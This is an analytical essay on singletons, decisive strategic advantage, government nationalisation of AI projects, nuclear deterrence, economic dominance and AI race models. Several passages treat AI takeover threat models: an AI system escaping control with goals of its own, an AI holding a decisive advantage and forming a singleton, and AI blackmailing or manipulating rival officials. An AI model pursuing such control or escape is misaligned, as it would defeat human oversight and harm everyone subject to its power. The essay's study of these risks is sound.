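# Would leading states seek to control AI development out of fear of a dominant singleton?

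## What a singleton is, and why states might fear one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Much discussion of singletons concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because several writers expect that a sufficiently advanced AI system could give whoever controls it lasting power over everyone else. Some of them argue that governments that saw such a system coming would take control of AI development at home and try to stop or join it abroad, because they would not want to live under a singleton created by someone else.

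### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom writes that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government in the ordinary sense is only one type of singleton. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. It could also be unobtrusive. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it.

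Bostrom argues that all these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain from joint restraint but none can rely on the others to hold back. He favours a singleton for this reason, provided it is a good one. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could also prevent a race to colonise space that would burn up shared resources, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts will happen without a singleton. It could steer humanity away from evolutionary pressures that lead to dreadful outcomes, and prevent one state, elite group or individual from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Bostrom concedes that the winner in that last case might also form a singleton, but argues that one already in place could have shared the benefits more fairly.

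The main danger is that the singleton turns out bad. States can turn bad too, but other states can limit the damage by overtaking the failing one, invading it, taking in its emigrants, passing on their technology, or giving its reformers a model to copy. None of this would work against a bad singleton, and a whole civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom lists two other drawbacks: extra layers of bureaucracy, and the risk of trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still hold significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky, which applies to any state considering sabotaging a rival.

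Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton. His evidence is mainly the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and he gives no date. He also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. To a government, permanence would probably be the worst feature of a singleton under foreign control. A country that loses a war can rebuild, find allies or wait for the victor to decline. Under a stable singleton, there is no outside power to ally with, and whoever runs it can stop any recovery that looks threatening.

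### Hegemony, weapons monopolies and decisive strategic advantage

A hegemon, the term in international relations for a dominant state, has much less control than a singleton would. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, an essay for The National Interest, the political scientist John Mearsheimer defines a hegemon as the only great power in the system. The smaller states around it still raise their own taxes and keep their own armies, and one of them may someday outgrow it. Mearsheimer doubts that any state can become a global hegemon, because great powers struggle to project force over oceans and nationalism makes a hostile country extremely hard to occupy and rule. He argues that the most a state can do is dominate its own region, as the United States does in the Western Hemisphere.

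His theory does supply a motive, though. States can never be sure of one another's intentions, and no higher authority will protect them, so a regional hegemon tries to stop any other great power from dominating its own region. Mearsheimer interprets American policy towards imperial and Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union this way. If leaders fight to prevent dominance of a distant region, one would expect them to react even more strongly to the prospect of a singleton.

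A monopoly on one weapon may also not be enough to dominate the world. Mearsheimer has written that a state with nuclear superiority over its rivals would effectively be the only great power, according to a quotation in getAbstract's summary of one of his books. Yet the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still built its own. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, and may require safety from both existing and future attacks. The requirements also change over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

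Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. The stricter definition is easier to apply. If a rival can still carry out one devastating strike, for example with submarine-launched missiles, the leader does not have the advantage, however far ahead it is in everything else.

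Such an advantage can be used to form a singleton, but its holder may leave it unused. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the obvious use, which would be to stop all other AI programmes by force. But Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in the late 1940s, and it did not form a singleton. He gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. People and governments get diminishing returns from most resources, so a state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of expanding it tenfold. Some leaders follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and few can foresee how an irreversible and unprecedented step will turn out. Conspirators must also fear each other, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then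 do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. A state may also hold back because of the harm involved, which for world conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable.

Superintelligence might remove much of this restraint. A state that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find a first strike far more tempting. If the AI system itself held the advantage, the other inhibitions might not apply to it. Bostrom concludes only that these considerations make it more likely that a power with a large enough lead would use that lead to form a singleton.

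### Three test cases

Whether a world federation counts as a singleton depends on which powers its members keep. It has both of the powers in Bostrom's definition if the federal level can tax, it alone commands armed force, and no member can block its decisions or leave with an army. The United Nations has neither power, since its members keep their own forces and the permanent members of the Security Council hold vetoes. Bostrom notes that even a complete government of the Earth would not count while independent space colonies lay within reach, because they could threaten it.

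Bostrom counts a self-enforcing moral code as a possible singleton, even though it has no capital, army or ruler. Such a code could tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough people adopted it and could check who complied, outsiders would do better by joining, and adoption could spread until it was universal. The code must also be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A code that only banned theft would presumably not do that, however widely people obeyed it. Governments would have little reason to fear this kind of singleton because no rival commands it, so writers who predict that states will fear a singleton have in mind one that somebody else commands.

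A company with an AI system that nobody can match is not necessarily a singleton. Its staff, offices and computers sit on some government's territory, and that government can tax it, break it up or take its assets. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He allowed for exceptions if capabilities changed very fast, especially if the change caught most of the world by surprise. The company would become a singleton only if its system let it defeat confiscation and every other challenge, at home and abroad. Otherwise, it has at most a possible route to a decisive strategic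 advantage, and the government with authority over it may be the one that takes that route.

### The prediction that states would take control

The worry about surprise comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the resulting challenges, including extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power, would arrive far faster than human institutions are fit to handle. An AI system could also escape control and act on goals that no state or company chose, with nobody able to correct it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects to any national race for dominance on the grounds that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to gain a decisive strategic advantage through them may be fundamentally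 flawed. A government looking at a foreign AI project therefore has reason to fear both that the rival may come to rule through its system and that the system may come to rule everyone, including the rival.

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. At the time, enthusiasts for fast progress were arguing that attempts to regulate AI would fail because jurisdictions compete. Two years later, in an abstract for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong argued that even a short lead could become overwhelming during an intelligence explosion. They concluded that states would have strong incentives to push AI research forward and to ensure government control over any system able to start such an explosion.

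Shulman and Armstrong gave two motives for this: distrust of rivals who might hold such complete power, and the wish to exploit it oneself. Only distrust is fear of someone else's singleton. Since both motives lead to the same policy, it will be hard to tell from a government's conduct which one it is acting on. The passage also describes incentives, and Shulman and Armstrong did not claim that governments would act on them. In fact, they thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from treaties on nuclear weapons, but expected coordination to be harder.

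Brian Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, made it a forecast. Unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, he thought, they would sooner or later stop leaving AI research to private firms. He expected the US military to seize the work of a company such as Google or Facebook eventually, unless it had secretly got further by itself. He allowed three exceptions:

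1. AI might leap ahead before anyone realised what was coming.
2. Private developers might stay underground long enough to escape notice, though better surveillance would make this harder.
3. Developers might move to a haven country where no government could take them over, though other countries might not tolerate such a place.

In each of these cases, the government fails to notice the project or can't reach it. None covers a government that knows about the project and could take it, but prefers to leave it where it is. Tomasik comes closer to that possibility when he softens his conclusion to say that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". His historical examples are weak evidence about whether the US government would seize a working private project. The Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb),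 the Space Race and ARPANET (a forerunner of the internet) show what that government can build when it tries hard, but it started all three itself.

Tomasik also quotes a 2010 footnote that casts some doubt on confiscation. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The discussion was not about ownership, but the answer suggests that fear of a foreign lead can also protect private developers, if officials believe that interfering would slow them down.

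In the best-known version of this prediction, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that governments "would likely seek to nationalize any project on their territory" that they thought was close to a takeoff, his word for the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Nationalisation means transferring a company or its assets to state ownership. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy what it could not acquire, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. If global institutions were strong by then, promising projects might come under international control instead.

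All of this depended on officials noticing, and in 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard. Bostrom expected them to start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be just around the corner, and he thought any project with sufficient progress to show "could then be promptly nationalized". He also gave reasons why this might not happen. A secret project could use an ordinary software business as a front. Respectable people might avoid the subject if it became associated with charlatans and hype. Industry groups might lobby to protect profitable lines of business, and political leaders might ignore good intelligence. Even the atomic bomb project began only after Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical after the project had reached full scale.

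Mark Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called the passage politically naive, especially for assuming that technology firms are not already bound up in the national security infrastructure. His post is a few lines long and does not develop the criticism. The criticism applies to the idea of a government outside the industry that discovers a dangerous project and suddenly intervenes, but much less to the prediction that states would end up in control. A government that already buys from AI companies, vets their staff and has access to their systems might get what it wants without taking ownership.

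Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, now argues against nationalisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) He objects that an American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence, and he prefers companies in which people and governments everywhere can buy shares. He still thinks that AGI companies may become more vulnerable to nationalisation than arms manufacturers are. They might earn very large windfall profits or become extremely central to national security, and they would employ few people for their size while being blamed for jobs lost to automation. Much of this is unrelated to singletons, since a government might seize such a company for its money or because voters had come to hate it.

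Bostrom also noted in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier AI project, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. This is only weak evidence against his earlier prediction, which was about governments that believe a takeoff is close. One of the obstacles he saw in 2014 has since shrunk. He thought AI research was hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer, while projects that needed a lot of physical capital would be easier to watch. The companies in his 2025 proposal have enough data centres to spread across several countries, and data centres are hard to hide.

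### The claim as four premises

The reasoning that runs from Shulman and Armstrong to Bostrom needs four premises.

1. AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that this is certain, since a power with superintelligence may never gain a large enough lead over the others.
2. Governments would recognise this in time. Alarm about AI in general is not enough: an essay in Persuasion in 2026, which reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from models made by the AI company Anthropic, complains that officials were still missing the larger threat of superintelligence.
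3. Governments would rate a singleton under someone else far below one under themselves. A government that expected a rival's system to treat everyone well, or expected all such systems to escape human control, would have less reason to want its own first.
4. Taking control is feasible and serves governments better than the alternatives, such as regulating the companies, working through them or negotiating a treaty. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* holds that current laws already suffice for a takeover if officials take AGI seriously. It also warns that state control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the race between countries more hostile.

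Leading states could seek to control AI development out of fear of a singleton even if no AI system can confer a decisive strategic advantage, as long as their leaders believe one might. They would not act on a real danger that their leaders dismissed. A government takeover of an AI company would not by itself confirm this fear, because the government may have wanted to stop cyberattacks, protect jobs or collect the profits. Better evidence would be officials who speak of permanent dominance by whoever develops advanced AI first, or who make sacrifices that those lesser worries could not justify.

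## Could AI put one actor beyond the reach of all others?

The idea that AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage depends on two claims. The first is that a modest lead in AI would grow into a very large lead in technology. The second is that this technology would let its owner overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists keeping the lead and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national project. A country could stay years ahead in AI and still have no safe way to disarm any of its rivals.

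### How a short lead could become a long one

Shulman and Armstrong worried that AI could upset the balance between leading militaries by speeding up research. A state with sole access to advanced AI systems for a few months or years might use them to speed up the development of everything else, and be many generations of technology ahead before its rivals could do the same. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a gap of one generation to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. They did not expect AI weapons themselves to upset the balance, because a state that lags slightly in drone warfare can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

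As a simple illustration, suppose the leader is L months ahead when its AI systems start to multiply the pace of its research by k. The follower reaches the same point L months later. By then the leader has made further progress that would have taken k × L months at the ordinary pace.

| Lead when acceleration begins | Gap at 2 times the ordinary pace | Gap at 10 times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
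| 7 weeks | 14 weeks | 70 weeks, or about 16 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 months, or over 3 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

Once the follower accelerates by the same factor, the gap in technology stops growing, and the follower passes each stage L months after the leader. But the gap keeps widening if the leader also has more computing power. If the leader runs at ten times the ordinary pace and the follower at five, the follower falls another five months of ordinary progress behind every month.

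These figures hold only if the speed-up stays constant, nothing leaks, and physical limits don't slow the research. A growing speed-up would widen the gap, but leaks and physical limits would shrink it. If the follower steals or copies half of what the leader discovers, a five-year lead shrinks to two and a half years. Shulman and Armstrong point out that gaps of several years between rivals are realistic, since the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. But they also note that the Soviet Union had the help of extensive espionage, and that Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project.

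Research also needs experiments, prototypes and factories. If half the time each advance takes is spent on work that can't be sped up, doing the other half ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. A six-month lead then equals about eleven months of progress at the old pace, rather than the five years it would equal if all the work went ten times faster. These delays probably affect software less than weapons development, so a country could be several years ahead in AI but have a much smaller lead in, say, submarine detection.

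The speed-up is also partly a choice. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, but Shulman and Armstrong warn that people could then no longer supervise the work in detail. A government that feared losing control of its own system might accept a slower pace and a smaller lead.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very large lead in AI would put one state beyond the reach of all others. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI, from current models to superintelligence, is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons. These weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before they existed, a country's safety from invasion depended on its forces, its economy and its allies.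 North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove a nuclear power's protection, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all its weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such an operation, many of them dependent on hardware that can break. Suppose a country has 200 targets, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target, it rises to about 82 per cent, which leaves almost one chance in five that at least one target survives.

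The attacker would not know these probabilities either, because nobody can test the whole operation in the real world and simulations depend on many assumptions and simplifications. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be intractable even for a quantum computer. Defenders can make the problem harder by adding decoys or moving submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

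A cyberattack might let an attacker avoid having to hit every launcher. Fearon responds that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now, and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The effects of a successful attack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government.

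He thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys could greatly increase the number of objects a defender has to track. If missile defences became almost perfect, nuclear states could deliver their bombs in other ways, such as by smuggling small devices into enemy cities or releasing underwater drones near ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences.

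Some of Fearon's limits apply however intelligent the system is. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose a line of attack, an AI system has no information about the result until the order goes out. A brilliant weapon design also needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting preferences.

Much of this depends on whether the defender has time to respond. Isolating command systems, building new delivery systems and hiding devices abroad might take years, and a follower facing a rival that moves ten times faster may have only months. Fearon accepts that speed of implementation could matter, at least for conventional forces. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors and weapons in great numbers, and faster research does not produce those immediately. Governments can also start on countermeasures now, before any rival accelerates.

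His point about testing is weakened by the fact that an attacker could practise some of the hardest parts of a strike. It could try to follow every enemy submarine for months and record how often it lost one. But it could not practise destroying every weapon at once, or learn in advance how enemy officers would react. Some leaders might accept poor odds if they thought a rival would soon be able to strike them. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely in the short run. He sees more danger in an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

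There may also be technologies that nobody has imagined. Shulman and Armstrong have many generations of progress in mind, while Fearon argues mostly from recognisable kinds of submarines, missiles and sensors. He expects this objection and compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy, in his view, would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not prove that the capability is impossible. A government that believed it was possible would still have a reason to control AI development, if only to stop it.

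Nuclear weapons also protect only the states that have them and perhaps their allies. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. If one side could disable the other's military networks while keeping its own secure, its conventional attacks might become far more effective, at least for a while. A leader in AI might therefore dominate most countries but still face a few it did not dare invade. That would fall short of the stricter definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

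### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a purely economic route and sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. In recent history, output has doubled roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes do not change, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays that way.

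AI that can do all cognitive and physical work could change this, because a country could spend its output on creating more labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and a is a constant. An economy that starts eight times larger also grows eight times faster at first. When the larger economy reaches infinity in this equation, the smaller one has grown by only 14 per cent. No real economy becomes infinite, but the argument requires only that output eventually doubles every couple of years or faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

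Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. If other countries trade freely with one another, they grow as one large economy, so a country with 25 per cent of world output would fall behind them. The leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The comparison has to be with output relative to everyone else's, since a 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold. An eightfold rise in relative output would give the United States about 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they might outgrow the rest as a bloc even if the United States could not do so alone.

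No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors in particular depend on steps in many parts of the world. Forethought considers a break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year or faster. The leader might also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

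The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single published graph made similar systems much easier for others to build. When companies sell access to their AI, foreign developers can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

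Commercial pressure to share AI would also be strong. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to foreign customers such as German factories, and the resulting machines would be in Germany. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to block many such sales and accept being poorer in the short run. Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this unless a small group seizes power. It thinks a group of allies is more likely to try it against authoritarian states, by extending the existing export controls on AI chips.

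A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an enormous advantage. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might not be able to claim much more than 60 per cent of what is in space, especially if other countries saw what was at stake.

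Forethought also finds it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI has $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world during a nine-month monopoly, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI, but later added that more advanced AI might make much faster doubling possible. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening during those nine months.

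Fearon's argument would hold even if one country produced 99 per cent of world output, because that country could still lose cities if it invaded a small nuclear power. But deterrence works best against invasion. A government could hardly threaten nuclear war each time a rival built a factory or launched a spacecraft, and no single step might seem worth the risk. The smaller state could survive, much as North Korea does, and still have no say in how the leader ran the rest of the world. The leader might then have most of what people fear in a singleton without meeting the strict definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

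### Subverting a rival from within

A leader in AI could also try to gain control of another country's politics. Fearon has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a rival's leaders, or the people who operate its nuclear weapons. He says a system that could persuade huge majorities of any opinion its owner chose would be a "God-like power", but he considers this fanciful. Judging by the effects of social media, he expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

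Division would still damage a rival by making it harder to raise taxes, build new defences, or agree on anything that required many people to cooperate. But paralysing a government is not the same as taking it over, and a divided nuclear power might be more dangerous to provoke than a united one.

Blackmail may also be a more serious threat than mass persuasion, because an attacker would need only a few well-placed people and an AI system might be able to study each of them closely. Large organisations guard against this by requiring several people to approve any action that could do serious damage. They developed these safeguards from experience with human spies, and it is hard to know how well they would hold against a much more capable opponent.

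### Acting on beliefs about AI

Leaders may have to decide long before anyone settles these arguments. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability between states depends less on the rate of progress towards advanced AI and its real effects than on what decision-makers believe about them. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain a monopoly on the technology might order a preventive attack. Fearon's reasons would restrain that leader only if advisers presented them and the leader found them convincing.

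Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first because they expect China to be better at using it. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company. Governments with these beliefs would spy on American companies and copy them, and would see little reason to attack.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a long period in which states cannot judge one another's capabilities is more dangerous than the arrival of advanced AI. During such a period, a government that wrongly takes the threat of dominance seriously wastes money and may start a needless conflict, but one that wrongly dismisses the threat may never be able to correct its mistake. A cautious government could therefore act on quite a small probability that Shulman and Armstrong are right.

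### How large the leads are

Individual AI models now hold the lead only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for 100 days. Seventeen models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. If progress sped up tenfold, a seven-week lead would still be worth about 16 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

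But how long a model stays at the top does not measure the size of its lead. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In its data, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed at the top in June 2026 with a score of 161.3, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. Had Claude Fable 5 scored half a point higher, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have ended after 47 days, though the two models would have been practically equal either way. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in The Decoder, also reports that the top spot now changes hands faster but with smaller jumps in capability.

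The seven-week figure also mostly reflects competition between American companies, which made all six of the longest-leading models. A government worried about a foreign singleton would want to know the gap between countries, which can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's data. Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scored 153.2, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true gap could be quite different, but at a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead would become about five years.

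Open-weight models give some idea of how fast abilities spread, because anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or eight index points, behind the best closed models, though eight points is about seven months of progress at the recent rate. In newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap is six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

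Government tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, support the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

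A model that trails the leader's can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader that wanted to be beyond everyone's reach would have to defend itself against models like this as well as its nearest rival.

All these figures cover models that developers have released or let outsiders test. A company or government could be further ahead with a system it kept to itself. The gaps also date from a period when companies sold access to their best models and openly published others. A government that took control could stop both, so the current rate of copying is a poor guide to how quickly rivals would catch up if the leader tried hard to prevent copying.

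### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The other number in the calculation is the speed-up, which is much harder to measure. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The trend since September 2024 has been a straight line, which an intelligence explosion should eventually bend upwards. But the units of the index are somewhat arbitrary, so practical gains could be growing even while the score rises steadily.

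Feedback alone does not lead to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI, like most technologies, has long had feedback loops, in which the output of today's systems becomes an input to tomorrow's. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" only for cases where AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In its models, this depends on a further condition beyond the full automation of AI research, which the paper notes some people have treated as sufficient.

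Automating AI research may not be enough to make progress accelerate. Suppose that each doubling of an AI system's ability makes research 50 per cent faster, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. Each doubling then takes a third longer than the last, so progress slows down even though AI systems do all the research. If each doubling instead made research three times as fast, each would take a third less time than the last, and progress would accelerate. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whether better systems speed up research by more than the remaining problems get harder.

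Some abilities needed for automated research are developing unevenly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56 per cent on a test in which AI systems can spend weeks rebuilding real computer programs from scratch. In another test, models played a complicated board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Researchers constantly have to learn from failed experiments, so a lasting weakness here would limit how much AI systems could speed up research.

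A government would find it hard to tell when a rival's research had begun to accelerate by itself. It would need to know whether progress came from AI systems getting better at research or from more staff and computing power. Epoch AI does not give a training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outsiders cannot easily make that comparison even for some of the most closely watched models.

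## Whose values the system would carry

A government would go to great lengths to prevent a rival's singleton only if it expected life under one to be much worse than life under its own. West Point cadets and staff apparently expected this when they told David Chalmers that a ban on advanced AI would only help a foreign power. In the footnote that Tomasik quotes, Chalmers adds that, by their reasoning, an American system would be risky for the US government, but a Chinese one, for example, would be far riskier. He thought an arms race might begin once people understood what an intelligence explosion could lead to.

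The footnote describes an informal conversation and does not explain why a Chinese system would be so much riskier. China might use the system for ends that Americans reject, or Chinese developers might be less careful. A government that feared only carelessness could help its rival make a safer system, but one that feared the rival's aims would gain little from doing so, because a safe and obedient system would still serve those aims.

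### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how such feelings affect the risks that competitors take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. It is also the chance that the team's system works as intended if the team wins.
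- Enmity, e, is how much worse the team rates a rival's safe success than its own. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0, whoever causes it.

Suppose there are two states, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's system works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Accepting defeat is therefore worth s(1 − e) to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to make up its disadvantage by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − D. Winning is then worth almost s − D. The follower will overtake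 if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is also the formula in the paper. For a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity | Highest safety the leader can afford | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept almost any risk for a chance to win. At 0.2, it can let a perfectly careful leader win and still get a payoff of 0.8. Overtaking would require cutting its own safety to 0.8, so it would gain nothing. The percentages show how much the danger can vary between races that are equally close, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real country's lead on this scale.

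*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare attitudes in an AI race between bitter enemies to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The slogan implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

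The formula also shows why someone might favour a bigger lead, since doubling the lead (D) improves the safety of the leader's system as much as halving enmity (e). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because it could use some of a healthy lead to work on safety. But fierce competition may make rivals more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader can still reach a safety level of only 0.4. Rendall and colleagues add that a government with a lead might not choose to use it for safety, and that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a preventive war first.

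### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and his co-authors also examined what happens when teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives the following risks of catastrophe:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
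|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
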